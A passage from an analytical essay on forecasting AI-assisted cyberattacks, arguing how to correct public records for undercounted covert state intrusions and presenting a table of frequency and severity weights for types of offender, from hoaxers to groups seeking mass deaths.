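The main argument for giving covert state actors more weight than the record suggests is that the record undercounts them. The usual objection is that nobody knows by how much. Six recorded cases can be used to justify any larger total if the assumed detection probability is low enough, and no evidence could disprove that total.

A forecaster can meet this objection by fixing the range of probabilities in advance and explaining the basis for it. The working-time method can set a ceiling on hidden intrusions. If a unit has enough staff for 50 intrusions a year, 300 hidden ones would need at least six such units, although AI may raise the number each can handle. The correction for late discovery can be checked against later findings. If six intrusions from a given year are on record at its end, and defenders have by then found 58 percent of those they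 will ever find, about four more should come to light. If none does after several years, the assumed delay was probably too long and the forecaster should lower the estimate. Later findings can't test the number of intrusions that nobody will ever find, so the range should stay wide, but the forecaster shouldn't widen it just because someone can imagine a more skilled spy.

Covert actors may also do more serious harm. Volt Typhoon could use its access to water and energy companies for sabotage in a war, which few hacktivists could match. Most spying, though, ends with stolen documents, and that harm is hard to express in dollars. Treating every covert intrusion as being as harmful as a wartime blackout would be as misleading as treating it like a defaced website. The nine-model researchers recommend modelling rare, extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to include them when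 estimating an average. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

AI may do more additional harm through skilled actors even if it helps them less than it helps amateurs. That smaller gain is the best argument against extra weight. Amateurs have more to learn from AI, and the largest increase in the nine models is for phishing by OC1 amateurs. But if 1,000 amateur attacks each do $10,000 of damage and AI triples the total, it adds $20 million. If 20 covert attacks each do $50 million of damage and AI increases the total by only 10 percent, it adds $100 million. Forecasters have to multiply the number of attacks, the damage per attack and the percentage increase to see this, but Anthropic's risk score is additive.

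It is also less clear than it was in 2025 that the gain is small. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic described in September 2026 used AI at every stage of its work and evidently found it useful. We can't tell from this case how much AI added, because the group already had the staff and knowledge to do much of the work by hand.

### Weights by type of offender

Each type of offender in the table below has two weights, because the types that attack most often may not be the ones that could do the most harm. The frequency weight is how much a type should contribute to a forecast of the number of real AI-assisted attacks, and the severity weight is how much it should contribute to a forecast of the worst outcomes. Both weights are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections, and better data on any type could change them.

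The original six types leave out secret groups that want to kill many people, such as Aum Shinrikyo, so the table adds them. These groups belong to no government and hide their preparations, and their failed attempts are especially poorly recorded.

| Type | What the public record measures | Direction of bias | Correction | Frequency weight | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status-seeking offender | Successes that someone wanted others to know about | Success rate too high; people counted more than once | Remove false claims, merge accounts, then divide by a high detection probability | High | Low, but higher once a dangerous capability becomes easy to use |
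| Hoaxer | Threats and fabrications that reached an audience | Far too high if counted as attempted attacks; misses the best fabrications | Record threats separately and count people as well as incidents | Very low for real attacks, high for emergency responses | Low |
| Profit-seeking criminal | Mostly victims who were listed publicly or went to the police | Too low, especially for small firms and quiet theft | Compare independent lists of victims and check against payments | High | Medium |
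| Hacktivist | Announced attacks, with the group's own account of the damage | Damage too high; unannounced attacks missing | Check the break-in, the victim and the damage separately | Medium | Low to medium, highest for attacks on industrial equipment |
| Covert state actor | Intrusions that defenders found and chose to publish | Too low, most of all for recent months | Divide by a range of low detection probabilities and by the share found so far; use 3 ÷ p if there are no cases | Medium, with a very wide range | High |
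| State front | Claims made under a false identity | Number roughly right or too high; wrong author | Move well-attributed cases to the government and don't count its own claims as separate evidence | Low to medium | Medium to high |
| Secret group seeking mass deaths | Plots exposed by arrests, defectors or a visible attack | Too low, especially for attempts that failed quietly | Use 3 ÷ p as an upper bound and rely more on tests of what AI lets novices do | Very low | Very high |
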